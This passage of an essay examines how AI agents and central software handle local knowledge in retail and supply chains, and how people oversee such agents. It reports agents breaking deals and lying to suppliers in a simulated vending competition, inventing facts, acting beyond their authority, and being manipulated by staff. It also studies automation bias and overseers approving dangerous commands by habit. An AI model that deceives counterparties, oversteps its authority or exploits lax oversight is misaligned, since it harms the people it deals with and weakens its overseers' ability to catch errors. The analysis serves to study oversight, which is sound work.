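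When the elasticity is below 4, a community that starts with any general knowledge moves toward a single positive level of it. More accurate AI lowers that level without causing a collapse. When the elasticity is above 4, a community with too little general knowledge loses all of it over time. A community with enough can keep it, but if the AI's accuracy passes a certain threshold, general knowledge disappears whatever the starting level. Compulsory training makes a collapse less likely by stopping people from cutting their effort too far.

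In the model, moderately accurate AI advice can leave people better off in the long run, and more effective pooling of what people learn always does. One of the paper's proposals is to deliberately limit the accuracy of AI advice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls this politically infeasible and favors better pooling of knowledge that people have checked.

The same critique points out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends, and objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension, where AI-generated data preserves some general knowledge even if people stop learning. The evidence so far is indirect. Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25%, but the lost posts may have included many questions that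 somebody had already answered.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. In the model, each cohort makes its choice and disappears, while in most workplaces older people stay on and can teach newer ones. The objection seems good for a hospital but weaker for a warehouse where few people stay for years.

A company also differs from the community in the model because it benefits when one picker's discovery helps a thousand others. Unlike the picker, it therefore has a reason to pay for learning. It may still not do so, particularly if the benefit would come after the manager responsible has moved on.

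A company that replaces several local systems with a central one may face a different loss. In another model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing specialized local AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject, though the overall effect could still be a gain.

### Target Canada's missing experience

The American retailer Target opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013 and put the business into creditor protection in January 2015. Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target* reconstructs the failure from interviews with close to 30 former employees. Target Canada was a new business with little knowledge to lose, so its failure is not an example of that loss.

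In the United States, Target ran on its own software, which its staff in Minneapolis understood well. Adapting it to handle Canadian dollars and French characters would have taken too long, so the Canadian business bought a system from SAP that nobody at Target really understood. When senior staff flew in to help with the overflowing warehouses, they couldn't do much because their experience was with different software.

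Young assistants had to get the details of about 75,000 products from suppliers and enter them against a deadline. They got a few weeks of training, while their American counterparts got months of training and a mentor. Some entered inches instead of centimeters, or put the dimensions in the wrong order. An internal team estimated that the information was right about 30% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States.

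The company stopped its merchandising work so everyone could check the data by hand. A buyer with 1,500 products and 50 fields for each had 75,000 entries to confirm. Even over two 50-hour weeks, that leaves less than five seconds per entry. The exercise removed the worst errors, but many remained when the stores opened.

A shipment of 1,000 toothbrushes might be recorded as ten boxes of 100 and arrive as four boxes of 250. The warehouse software then couldn't process it, and workers put it aside. In the stores, automatic replenishment depended on the exact dimensions of products and shelves, so the company switched it off, and employees walked the aisles checking each shelf, which was slow and caused new errors. Meanwhile, head office's records often listed the missing goods as in stock.

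Inexperience did contribute, because the assistants often didn't know enough to question a supplier's figures. But in 2014 Target installed an automatic check that rejected errors such as a product code with a missing digit, and the data improved greatly. Software could therefore do part of what experienced staff would have done. Target already had such checks in the United States but had left them out in Canada for lack of time. It was hurrying to open because it had bought an entire chain's leases and didn't want to pay rent on closed stores.

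Strategy was a separate problem. Headquarters had forecast sales as if the new stores were established American ones. By late 2014 the shelves were much better stocked, but sales were still disappointing. In its court filing, *Factum of the Applicants* (2015), Target Canada blamed problems of scale, the supply chain, prices and product mix, and the lack of an online shop. It projected losses of more than C$2.5 billion by the end of January 2015, over three times what it had planned. It is hard to tell how much of that the supply chain caused, because customers who found empty shelves in 2013 may not have returned after stocking improved.

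### The reports that Woolworths stores lost

Woolworths, the Australian supermarket group, had established routines that it could lose when it moved its merchandising to SAP. The rollout took six years and cost $200 million, according to iTnews' *Woolworths writes down millions in IT assets*. When the system went live in mid-2015 at Big W, the group's discount department store chain, the chain couldn't process orders for suppliers, which led to empty shelves and millions in lost sales.

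Each of the group's supermarkets had received a daily profit and loss statement, but the new system couldn't produce one because it was incompatible with the way the company collected data. Brad Banducci, the chief executive, said in iTnews' *Woolworths makes fixing IT a priority* that at times the company had "lost visibility on sales and profit performance". Without yesterday's figures, even an experienced store manager is less able to tell whether the central plan suits her store. The system took about a year to become stable.

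*Woolworth's Australia*, an unsigned account, blames lost institutional memory. It reports that the company had not properly documented its daily procedures, and that senior staff who knew them left during the long changeover. This is plausible, since those staff might have warned that the reports would stop. But I would not put much weight on the account, because it cites no source and describes the missing reports as weekly, while iTnews describes them as daily.

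The group's largest loss of the period came from a bad investment rather than a software fault. ESM Magazine reports an A$3 billion charge for Masters, the group's failed home-improvement chain. Big W's troubles with shared systems have lasted longer. After Big W lost $35 million in the 2025 financial year, Woolworths decided to move it to a "standalone, fit-for-purpose" platform, according to iTnews' *Woolworths cuts Big W loose from shared technology stack*.

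### Back to paper in 2025

A sudden outage is a cleaner test of local knowledge than a botched launch, because the software was working the day before. Cyberattacks caused such outages at three large companies in 2025.

The British retailer Marks and Spencer kept its shops open after a cyberattack in April, but stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks. Staff went back to manual processes to move food, and the company reported gaps on shelves and extra waste and logistics costs. It estimated that the attack would reduce operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and savings. Much of that came from lost online sales, so the figure doesn't measure how badly people ordered food by hand.

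United Natural Foods, an American wholesaler and the main supplier of Whole Foods, shut down its systems in June. It kept some deliveries going manually while shops ran short, and restored electronic ordering and invoicing about three weeks later. The company expected to lose $350 million to $400 million in sales and $50 million to $60 million in net income. Its annual sales were about $31 billion, so the expected loss was equal to between four and five days of sales.

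The Japanese brewer Asahi lost its domestic ordering and shipping systems at the end of September. Staff took orders by phone and fax and wrote them down by hand. The breweries restarted within days, but the company could ship only part of its range at first and had to postpone its financial results. Electronic ordering came back in December, but Asahi did not expect distribution to return to normal until February 2026.

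In each case people kept familiar goods moving to familiar customers, but they couldn't match the software's volume or handle a full range of products across hundreds of destinations. This is evidence of how much the central systems normally contribute, as well as of what staff still know.

The outages are a poor test of whether skills have faded, though, because an attack takes away the stock records and order forms along with the software's decisions. Even a manager who ordered well in 1990 had her own paper records to work from. A better test would compare stores during the same outage to see whether those with long-serving managers ran short less often.

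Staff may also cope much better in the first outage than in a later one. If 15% of the managers who once ordered by hand leave each year, 85% remain after one year but only 20% after ten, and those who remain won't have ordered by hand for ten years. A company that handled an outage on paper in 2025 may not be able to do so again in 2035.

Workarounds can hide the problem when equipment works badly but doesn't fail outright. Beane found in his doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, that patients did just as well when surgical teams had to use an unreliable, poorly maintained robot, because the staff did extra work to compensate.

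### Tires made during a strike

A strike can remove experienced workers while leaving the equipment in place. In 1994, workers at a Bridgestone/Firestone tire plant in Decatur, Illinois, walked out after the company demanded concessions, and the company brought in replacements. In *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations* (2004), the economists Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas compared tires from Decatur with tires from the company's other plants and found that those made in Decatur during the dispute failed more often. They estimated that the additional defects caused more than 40 deaths.

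Krueger and Mas thought bad relations between the company and its workers were a more likely cause of the defects than the replacements' inexperience. Defects were particularly high in early 1994, when the company was demanding concessions and its regular workers were still building the tires, and again when returning strikers worked alongside large numbers of replacements. The months in which replacements did much of the work without the strikers were not the worst, although one would expect them to be if inexperience had been the main cause. The monthly data couldn't show who had built each tire, however.

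## Trials of AI agents running shops, stock and internal operations

Software such as Amazon's forecasting model or UPS's ORION makes one kind of decision, and people handle the rest. Since 2025, companies and researchers have tried giving an AI agent nearly all of a business's decisions, from finding suppliers to setting prices and hiring staff. The businesses are small or simulated, and only some of the agents' mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge.

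### The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic describes letting its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, built the system and restocked the shop. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes for much less than they had cost.

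A second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, did much better. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared and that the business had expanded to New York and London. The newer models probably helped, but Anthropic also changed the agent's tools and instructions, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. In the first phase, it had quoted low prices and optimistic delivery dates. Its prices then rose and its quoted waits got longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory because they help staff avoid repeating past mistakes.

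Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and decided financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, shared many of its blind spots, and relied on it to report what was happening.

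These models are now old. Andon Labs was testing Claude Opus 5 by July 2026, so the 2025 losses are a poor guide to what the best agents can do today.

### Real shops and a simulated street

By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking.

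In April 2026 its first full shop, Andon Market, was open in San Francisco. The shop's agent, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Ben's Bites' *Inside Andon Market*, which relays a New York Times report. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. It also chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. Axios reporters who visited the shop saw employees greeting customers and restocking the shelves (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

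Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. It made errors in staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, including the candle order reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

Andon Labs has since opened cafés. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that directs others responsible for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Another of the company's agents, Mona, brought in 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on one event for publicity, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence. That loss may have been a sensible investment, and sales figures without costs don't show whether the business is viable.

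The company's simulated test, Vending-Bench, allows cleaner comparisons. In the second version, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and the score is the average of five runs, according to the research organization Epoch AI. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, as *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* explains. It has to find suppliers and negotiate with them by email, and some quote unreasonable prices, deliver late or go out of business.

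In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on the same simulated street. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. This behavior is alarming, but it has little to do with missing knowledge, since Opus 5 had the terms of the deals it broke.

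### Which errors came from missing facts

The clearest case of a missing local fact in the office shop was theft. An employee reported seeing several people take things from the fridge without paying, which Claudius had no other way to find out. Without the report, its records would have kept listing goods that were no longer there, as with the shoplifted detergent.

Claudius then handled the news badly, in ways that better information about the fridge would not have prevented. It proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It also offered the employee who had reported them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

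Some facts were in the records but not shown to the agent. In the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs made sure Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. Ralph, the factory scheduler, knew a similar kind of fact, namely which parts nobody had made for months.

Claudius also invented facts. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* reports that in the first phase Claudius made up an account on the payment service Venmo. It also insisted that it could deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, and sent the security staff panicked messages. Its optimistic delivery dates were also guesses, a more ordinary form of the same fault. Making it look the dates up helped because suppliers publish them, but a lookup can't supply a fact that nobody has written down.

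Many of the other errors came from customers who were trying to cause them. During a vote on a name for the manager agent, one employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius then announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to give the post back to Seymour. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that journalists also quickly manipulated an agent that ran a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom.

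Other mistakes came from poor judgement. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A federal law is not local knowledge, and a model can easily look it up.

Luna's candle order is harder to classify. It may reflect missing local knowledge, since a new shop has no sales history and a shopkeeper from the neighborhood might have known that people there buy few candles. Or the order may have been so large that anyone should have questioned it.

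In the office shop, the person who caught a mistake was usually an employee who happened to be reading the conversation. The setting was unusually favorable for catching mistakes because the customers worked for an AI company, enjoyed looking for flaws and talked about them openly. They also caused many of the errors they found, so the mix of errors would be different in a warehouse, where fewer people are trying to trick the software and nobody has much time to watch it.

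### Agents that order from each other

Researchers have also put agents in charge of simulated supply chains, usually in the Beer Game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide weekly how much to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take weeks. Players tend to forget about goods already on the way, so they order again. Small changes in what customers buy then become large swings in the factory's orders, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

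Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, compared AI agents with teams drawn from more than 100 students. With no special adjustments, agents running on GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and those running on the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower. With a spending limit and shared data on customer demand, the best result was costs 80% lower than the students'. Earlier research suggests that experienced managers perform about as well as students, so this is a real success for the agents.

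Costs varied widely between runs. Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst one. The reported savings imply that the student teams' costs averaged between about 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's worst game therefore cost clearly more than a typical student game, while Qwen's worst cost 2,847, less than half the student average.

Long and colleagues asked the model for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the results still varied widely. They conclude that the model reasoned badly about the problem, for example by overreacting to backlogs, so it mostly made the same mistake each time it was asked. Further training on the costs of the whole chain worked better, and so did a simple spending limit. The limit stopped agents from panic buying and cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%.

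Every model did better when it received the current week's customer demand. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it helped GPT-4o mini, an old model, a great deal, but the more advanced models did worse than they had with the current week's figure alone. A company can't assume that an agent will make better decisions if it is given everything the staff know.

A newer experiment, *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), tested three current but small models: GPT-6 Luna (an OpenAI model, unrelated to the shop's agent), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. Each model ran all four companies in a supply chain for 12 periods, and in some games a fire stopped the supplier's production. Customers got at least 94% of what they ordered in every game. But the retailer's orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, and the supplier's 13 to 179 times as much. With a script that passed on each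 order it received, orders varied about as much as demand, except at the supplier during the fire.

The swings came largely from ordering in batches. Customers bought about 12 units each period, but a typical retailer run by GPT-6 Luna ordered 0, then 18 three times, then 12, 0, 0, 24 and 24. Orders had no fixed cost that would have justified batching them.

Amar also found a fault in the experiment's records. When the model returned no valid answer, because it hit a rate limit or used up its whole allowance on reasoning, the system recorded an order for zero units. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions in the first round. Failed calls therefore looked the same in the log as decisions to order nothing, so Amar changed the system to record them separately.

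The results were unstable even without failed calls. When Amar repeated one of the GPT-6 Luna games with identical customer demand, the supplier's ratio rose from 8 to 134. *MANGO Arena* used only three demand patterns, so it can't establish how a particular model responds to a fire. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found the bullwhip effect among agents, but their orders varied much less than those of human players in earlier studies.

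According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), agents, like the human players, tend not to count everything that is on order. This is poor judgement rather than missing information, because each company's records include its own orders. These games can't show much about local knowledge because the designers put every relevant fact into the simulation, so there is no leaking cap or blocked loading bay for a worker to notice.

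### An outdated page at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents within a week. During one of them, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) gives two accounts of the cause.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident involving AI tools, according to the company, an engineer acted on advice from an AI agent that had drawn a wrong conclusion from an old internal wiki page.

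Internal documents suggest a wider problem. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but this reference was deleted before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who ran the meeting, wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the site's most important parts. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools and said the meeting was a routine review.

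The two accounts overlap, because an engineer who acts on an agent's advice is making an AI-assisted change even if a person writes the code. Amazon may also have been counting only that week's incidents. The deletion could mean the first version was wrong, or that somebody found it embarrassing. The documents give reason to doubt that this was a single mishap, but they don't show how many earlier incidents had the same cause.

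If Amazon's account is right, this was an error of the second kind, an out-of-date fact. An agent's summary can leave out signs that a page is old, such as a last edit years ago or a mention of a system the company has retired. An engineer reading the page itself might notice those signs, or hear from a colleague that nobody uses the page any more, though engineers could also be misled by old pages before such tools existed. Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers since October, many of them middle managers. Some of those workers may have known which pages to ignore, but nobody has reported a link between the layoffs and this error.

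Agents can also miss facts that are up to date. Coding agents working on old systems used a company's existing code less than 60% of the time, according to a report by the vendor DesignVerse, described in *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026). DesignVerse applied this figure to "unmanaged" agents, so it may have an interest in making them look bad. The problem is still plausible. If a company already has a function that calculates sales tax and an agent writes another, both may work until the tax changes and somebody updates only one.

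### How much still needs a person

AI companies have handed more of their internal work to agents than most companies have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. Before AI wrote them, large programs were often too big for any one person to understand fully, but each part usually had an author who could explain it.

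Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that about 88% of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The laboratory's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development.

The 88% figure doesn't show why people were needed. An engineer might have supplied local knowledge, such as the fact that another team depended on an old file, or might only have chosen between two workable designs. The figure also counts a one-line correction and a redesign equally, as one change each.

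It may already be too high. In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Leading a piece of work differs from completing a code change without help, so the two companies' figures can't be ranked.

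### What an agent can do that an optimizer can't

An agent can read in an email that the shop across the road has closed, whereas an optimizer can use that news only if somebody has built a data field for it. Google DeepMind describes "skills", often simple text files, that tell an agent how to do a task, and says laboratories can give their agents access to old notebooks. One of its biologists, Natasha Latysheva, has written parts of her research process into such files. This makes it much easier to pass on knowledge that stays with one person only because nobody has asked for it. It helps less with knowledge that a person can't describe, and a text file goes out of date as easily as a wiki page.

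When a store manager wants 60 cases of detergent instead of 40, an agent can also ask her what has changed and follow up on her answer, while an ordinary ordering system can at most offer her a list of reasons to choose from. But the agent first has to find out that there is something to ask about. Claudius, for example, learned of the thefts because an employee volunteered the information.

An agent that can take staff at their word can learn of a theft from an honest employee, but it can also be fooled by one who falsely claims that a whole department voted for "Big Dawg". Suppose staff send an agent 100 pieces of news a month. It earns the company $10 by acting on each of the 95 that are true, and loses $300 by acting on each of the five that are false. The gains come to $950 and the losses to $1,500, so the company would do better with an optimizer that can't read the messages. If checking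 costs $3 a message and catches four of the five false ones, the company comes out $350 ahead with the agent.

Agents can also change their plans midway. If a supplier cancels, an agent can find another the same afternoon, while a planning system usually has to wait until someone corrects the record and reruns the calculation. In the supply chain games, however, the freedom to reconsider every order led to large swings, and agents made different choices in identical games. Engineers can adjust the threshold at which staffing software moves a worker, but an agent may have no such threshold.

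A company can use both an agent and an optimizer. The agent could find out whether the shop across the road has closed, change the demand forecast, and leave the order quantity to the optimizer, as the merchants did in the spare-parts experiment.

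## What the record predicts about overseeing AI agents

A company that lets an AI agent order stock or draw up rosters will usually want someone to oversee it. People have long overseen software in warehouses, shops and factories, and their experience supports five predictions about overseeing agents. Any of these could be wrong, so each needs to be paired with a finding that would refute it.

### Fewer overrides won't prove the agent right

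A falling override rate doesn't show whether an agent's decisions have improved, because managers may also override it less when they are tired, out of practice, or under pressure to leave it alone.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 100 wrong. Managers catch and override 60 of the errors, so 40 get through. A year later, the dashboard shows only 30 overrides a month. This could be because the agent now makes 50 errors and managers still catch 60% of them, so 20 get through. It could also be because the agent still makes 100 errors and managers catch only 30%, so 70 get through.

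Amazon's target of fewer interventions by its warehouse managers had this weakness.

Something similar has happened with a coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, which at the time normally asked for permission before running a command. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The later commands were presumably just as dangerous. The drop seems more likely to come from fatigue or habit than from the testers who reached 50 requests being hastier to begin with.

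People may also intervene less because an agent has improved. Interventions by Anthropic's engineers fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Anthropic could tell that the agent had improved because it measured success separately. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest tracking how often people disagree with an agent and treating a decline as a warning sign, because it may mean "growing acquiescence rather than improving agent quality".

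The prediction would be wrong if auditors at many companies checked the decisions staff had accepted and found that errors had fallen about as fast as overrides.

### Results will look better than the decisions

Staff will quietly repair many of an agent's errors, because the customer wants the parcel today and fixing a fault is often quicker than reporting it. If an agent sends 12 of 100 deliveries to the wrong dock and workers carry ten of them to the right one in time, headquarters sees a success rate of 98% for an agent that was right 88% of the time. If the company then cuts staff because the agent seems to be doing well, there may be nobody free to correct its errors. An agent that learns from results may also keep choosing the wrong dock, because most of those deliveries were recorded as successes.

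Staff at the ENGINECO engine plant marked good parts as faulty to get around a broken storage tower. Production continued, and the only sign of trouble elsewhere was an odd defect figure.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's program contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. In a billing task, for example, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 usable cases, so someone who saw only the finished programs would have counted 43 of the agent's 71 defects.

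Those participants were assigned to check, and the researchers recorded what they did. In an ordinary software company, the version history would also preserve many repairs. A worker who carries a parcel across a yard leaves no such record, and there is still little evidence from physical operations run by agents. In Anthropic's office shop, employees mostly pointed out the agent's mistakes openly, but they enjoyed doing so.

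To test the prediction, observers could follow a random sample of shifts and write down every correction staff make. The prediction would be wrong if the results would have been about the same without those corrections, or if the company's records already contained nearly all of them.

### Overseers will approve by habit

People who no longer do the work will come to approve an agent's decisions without examining them. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

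*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the software didn't flag. A store manager who approves an agent's order for far too many candles makes an error of commission. If she doesn't notice that the agent has stopped ordering detergent, she makes an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to prevent with an approval button, because there is no order for her to review.

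How common automation bias is depends on who does the checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. A store manager who has to face customers when a shelf is empty has more reason to check an order than a paid online participant does. But she may lose her expertise if she stops ordering, and a head office employee who approves orders for 300 stores won't see the shelves at all.

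Anthropic's figures on its coding agent are the best evidence so far about what people do when they have to approve an agent's actions. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command. That doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most commands are safe, and if only one in a hundred deserved refusal, 97% would be too low. More worryingly, testers in an experiment with dangerous commands caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic, which was about to replace these requests with an automated check, had an interest in the result. Still, real users could do much better than 13.6% and miss most dangerous commands.

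The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task. A plan describes what the agent will do, so a user who knows what she wants can judge it without working out what a line of code would delete. Habitual approval may therefore result partly from asking people the wrong questions too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 290 reports about agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't show what the command would do to their files.

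Users also oversee an agent differently as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, newer users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of their sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, which could be better than clicking to approve every request.

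Part of the change may be mechanical, though, because someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces the study's note that manual approval was the default setting, so some users may have been adjusting the product to their taste. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

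People often don't realize they have missed something. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had failed to fix a hidden defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required automatic check, but often only by rerunning the existing example or asking the agent to review its own work. In the billing task, a test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error at once, because the balance should have been zero.

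A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task the agent had visibly failed. When one successful task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Only six people were in that second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop holds up, an agent that is nearly always right is hard to oversee because its visible failures are too rare to keep people careful.

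Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, because the policies assume that they can, governments can adopt faulty algorithms with a false sense of security and leave low-level staff to take the blame. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. US policymakers still treat a human in the loop as the default safeguard, as Spatola (2026) points out in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

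Green notes that much of the analysis also applies outside government. It seems too sweeping for shops and warehouses, where car-parts buyers and fashion managers made some very profitable overrides. But those people still worked in the trade every day, so a company should worry more about an overseer whose only job for the past year has been to approve decisions.

Planted errors could test this prediction. It is wrong if people who have spent a year only approving decisions catch as large a share of the errors as people who still make such decisions by hand.

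### Agents will act on outdated records

An agent that relies on written records will act on some that are no longer true, unless someone on site corrects them. This is partly because it reads so much. If 2% of a company's internal pages are out of date and an agent uses 20 pages for a task, the chance that at least one is out of date is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. For an employee who reads three pages and asks a colleague about the rest, the chance is about 6%, though the colleague may be wrong too.

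Operations have had this problem for as long as they have kept records, as the supermarket stock counts showed. The closest case involving an AI agent is the Amazon outage in March 2026, which the company attributed to advice an agent had drawn from an old wiki page.

Reading more can also help, because an agent may find a newer page that contradicts the old one. It can also check when somebody last edited a page, or notice that three deliveries to the same dock have failed. So the prediction is mainly about changes that have not yet left any other trace, such as when a supplier tells a planner on the phone that caps will now take three weeks.

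One remedy is for the agent to list its assumptions, so that the planner can see "caps: two weeks" and correct it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a version of this, an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not noticeably more accurate. The tasks involved answering questions, so the participants had no special knowledge to check the assumptions against. A planner who has just spoken to the supplier might do better.

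A company could test the prediction by recording changes at its sites and delaying staff reports of those changes to the agents at some sites, chosen at random from those where a delay would do no serious harm. The prediction would fail if the agents at those sites stopped relying on the old facts about as quickly as agents that received the reports on time.

### Enforcement will come before measurement

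Firms will go from treating an AI agent's decisions as advice to enforcing them before they know how valuable their staff's overrides were. They can easily budget the expected savings from enforcement, but they need an experiment to measure the value of overrides, and few overrides are left to study once enforcement begins.

Amazon's plans for hard enforcement in its warehouses seem to fit this pattern. Zalando and the car-parts retailer did measure their overrides, but they worked with researchers, which probably makes them unusual.

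Anthropic's own decision counts partly against the prediction. On August 14, 2026, it began replacing user approval of each action with an automated check as the default in Claude Code for most individual and team customers. It had first spent several months testing how useful these approvals were. In the experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it had allowed.

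The experiment covered only commands that were dangerous on their face, so it couldn't show what users achieve by refusing a harmless-looking command because a colleague is still using the file. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The automated check is a new default rather than hard enforcement, since users can still switch back to manual approval, and its effects were measured well compared with those of the changes in Amazon's warehouses.

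The prediction would be wrong if most companies that gave agents the final say had first enforced the agent's choice in a random share of disputes and compared the results.

### Where agents differ from the older software

All five predictions assume that agents, like central optimizers, will lack the facts that people on the spot have. That assumption may be wrong, because agents can ask for those facts, which the ordering and staffing software of the past decade mostly did not do. According to ai-agent-economy, Anthropic found in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that its coding agent stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that agents check in more often as tasks get more complex.

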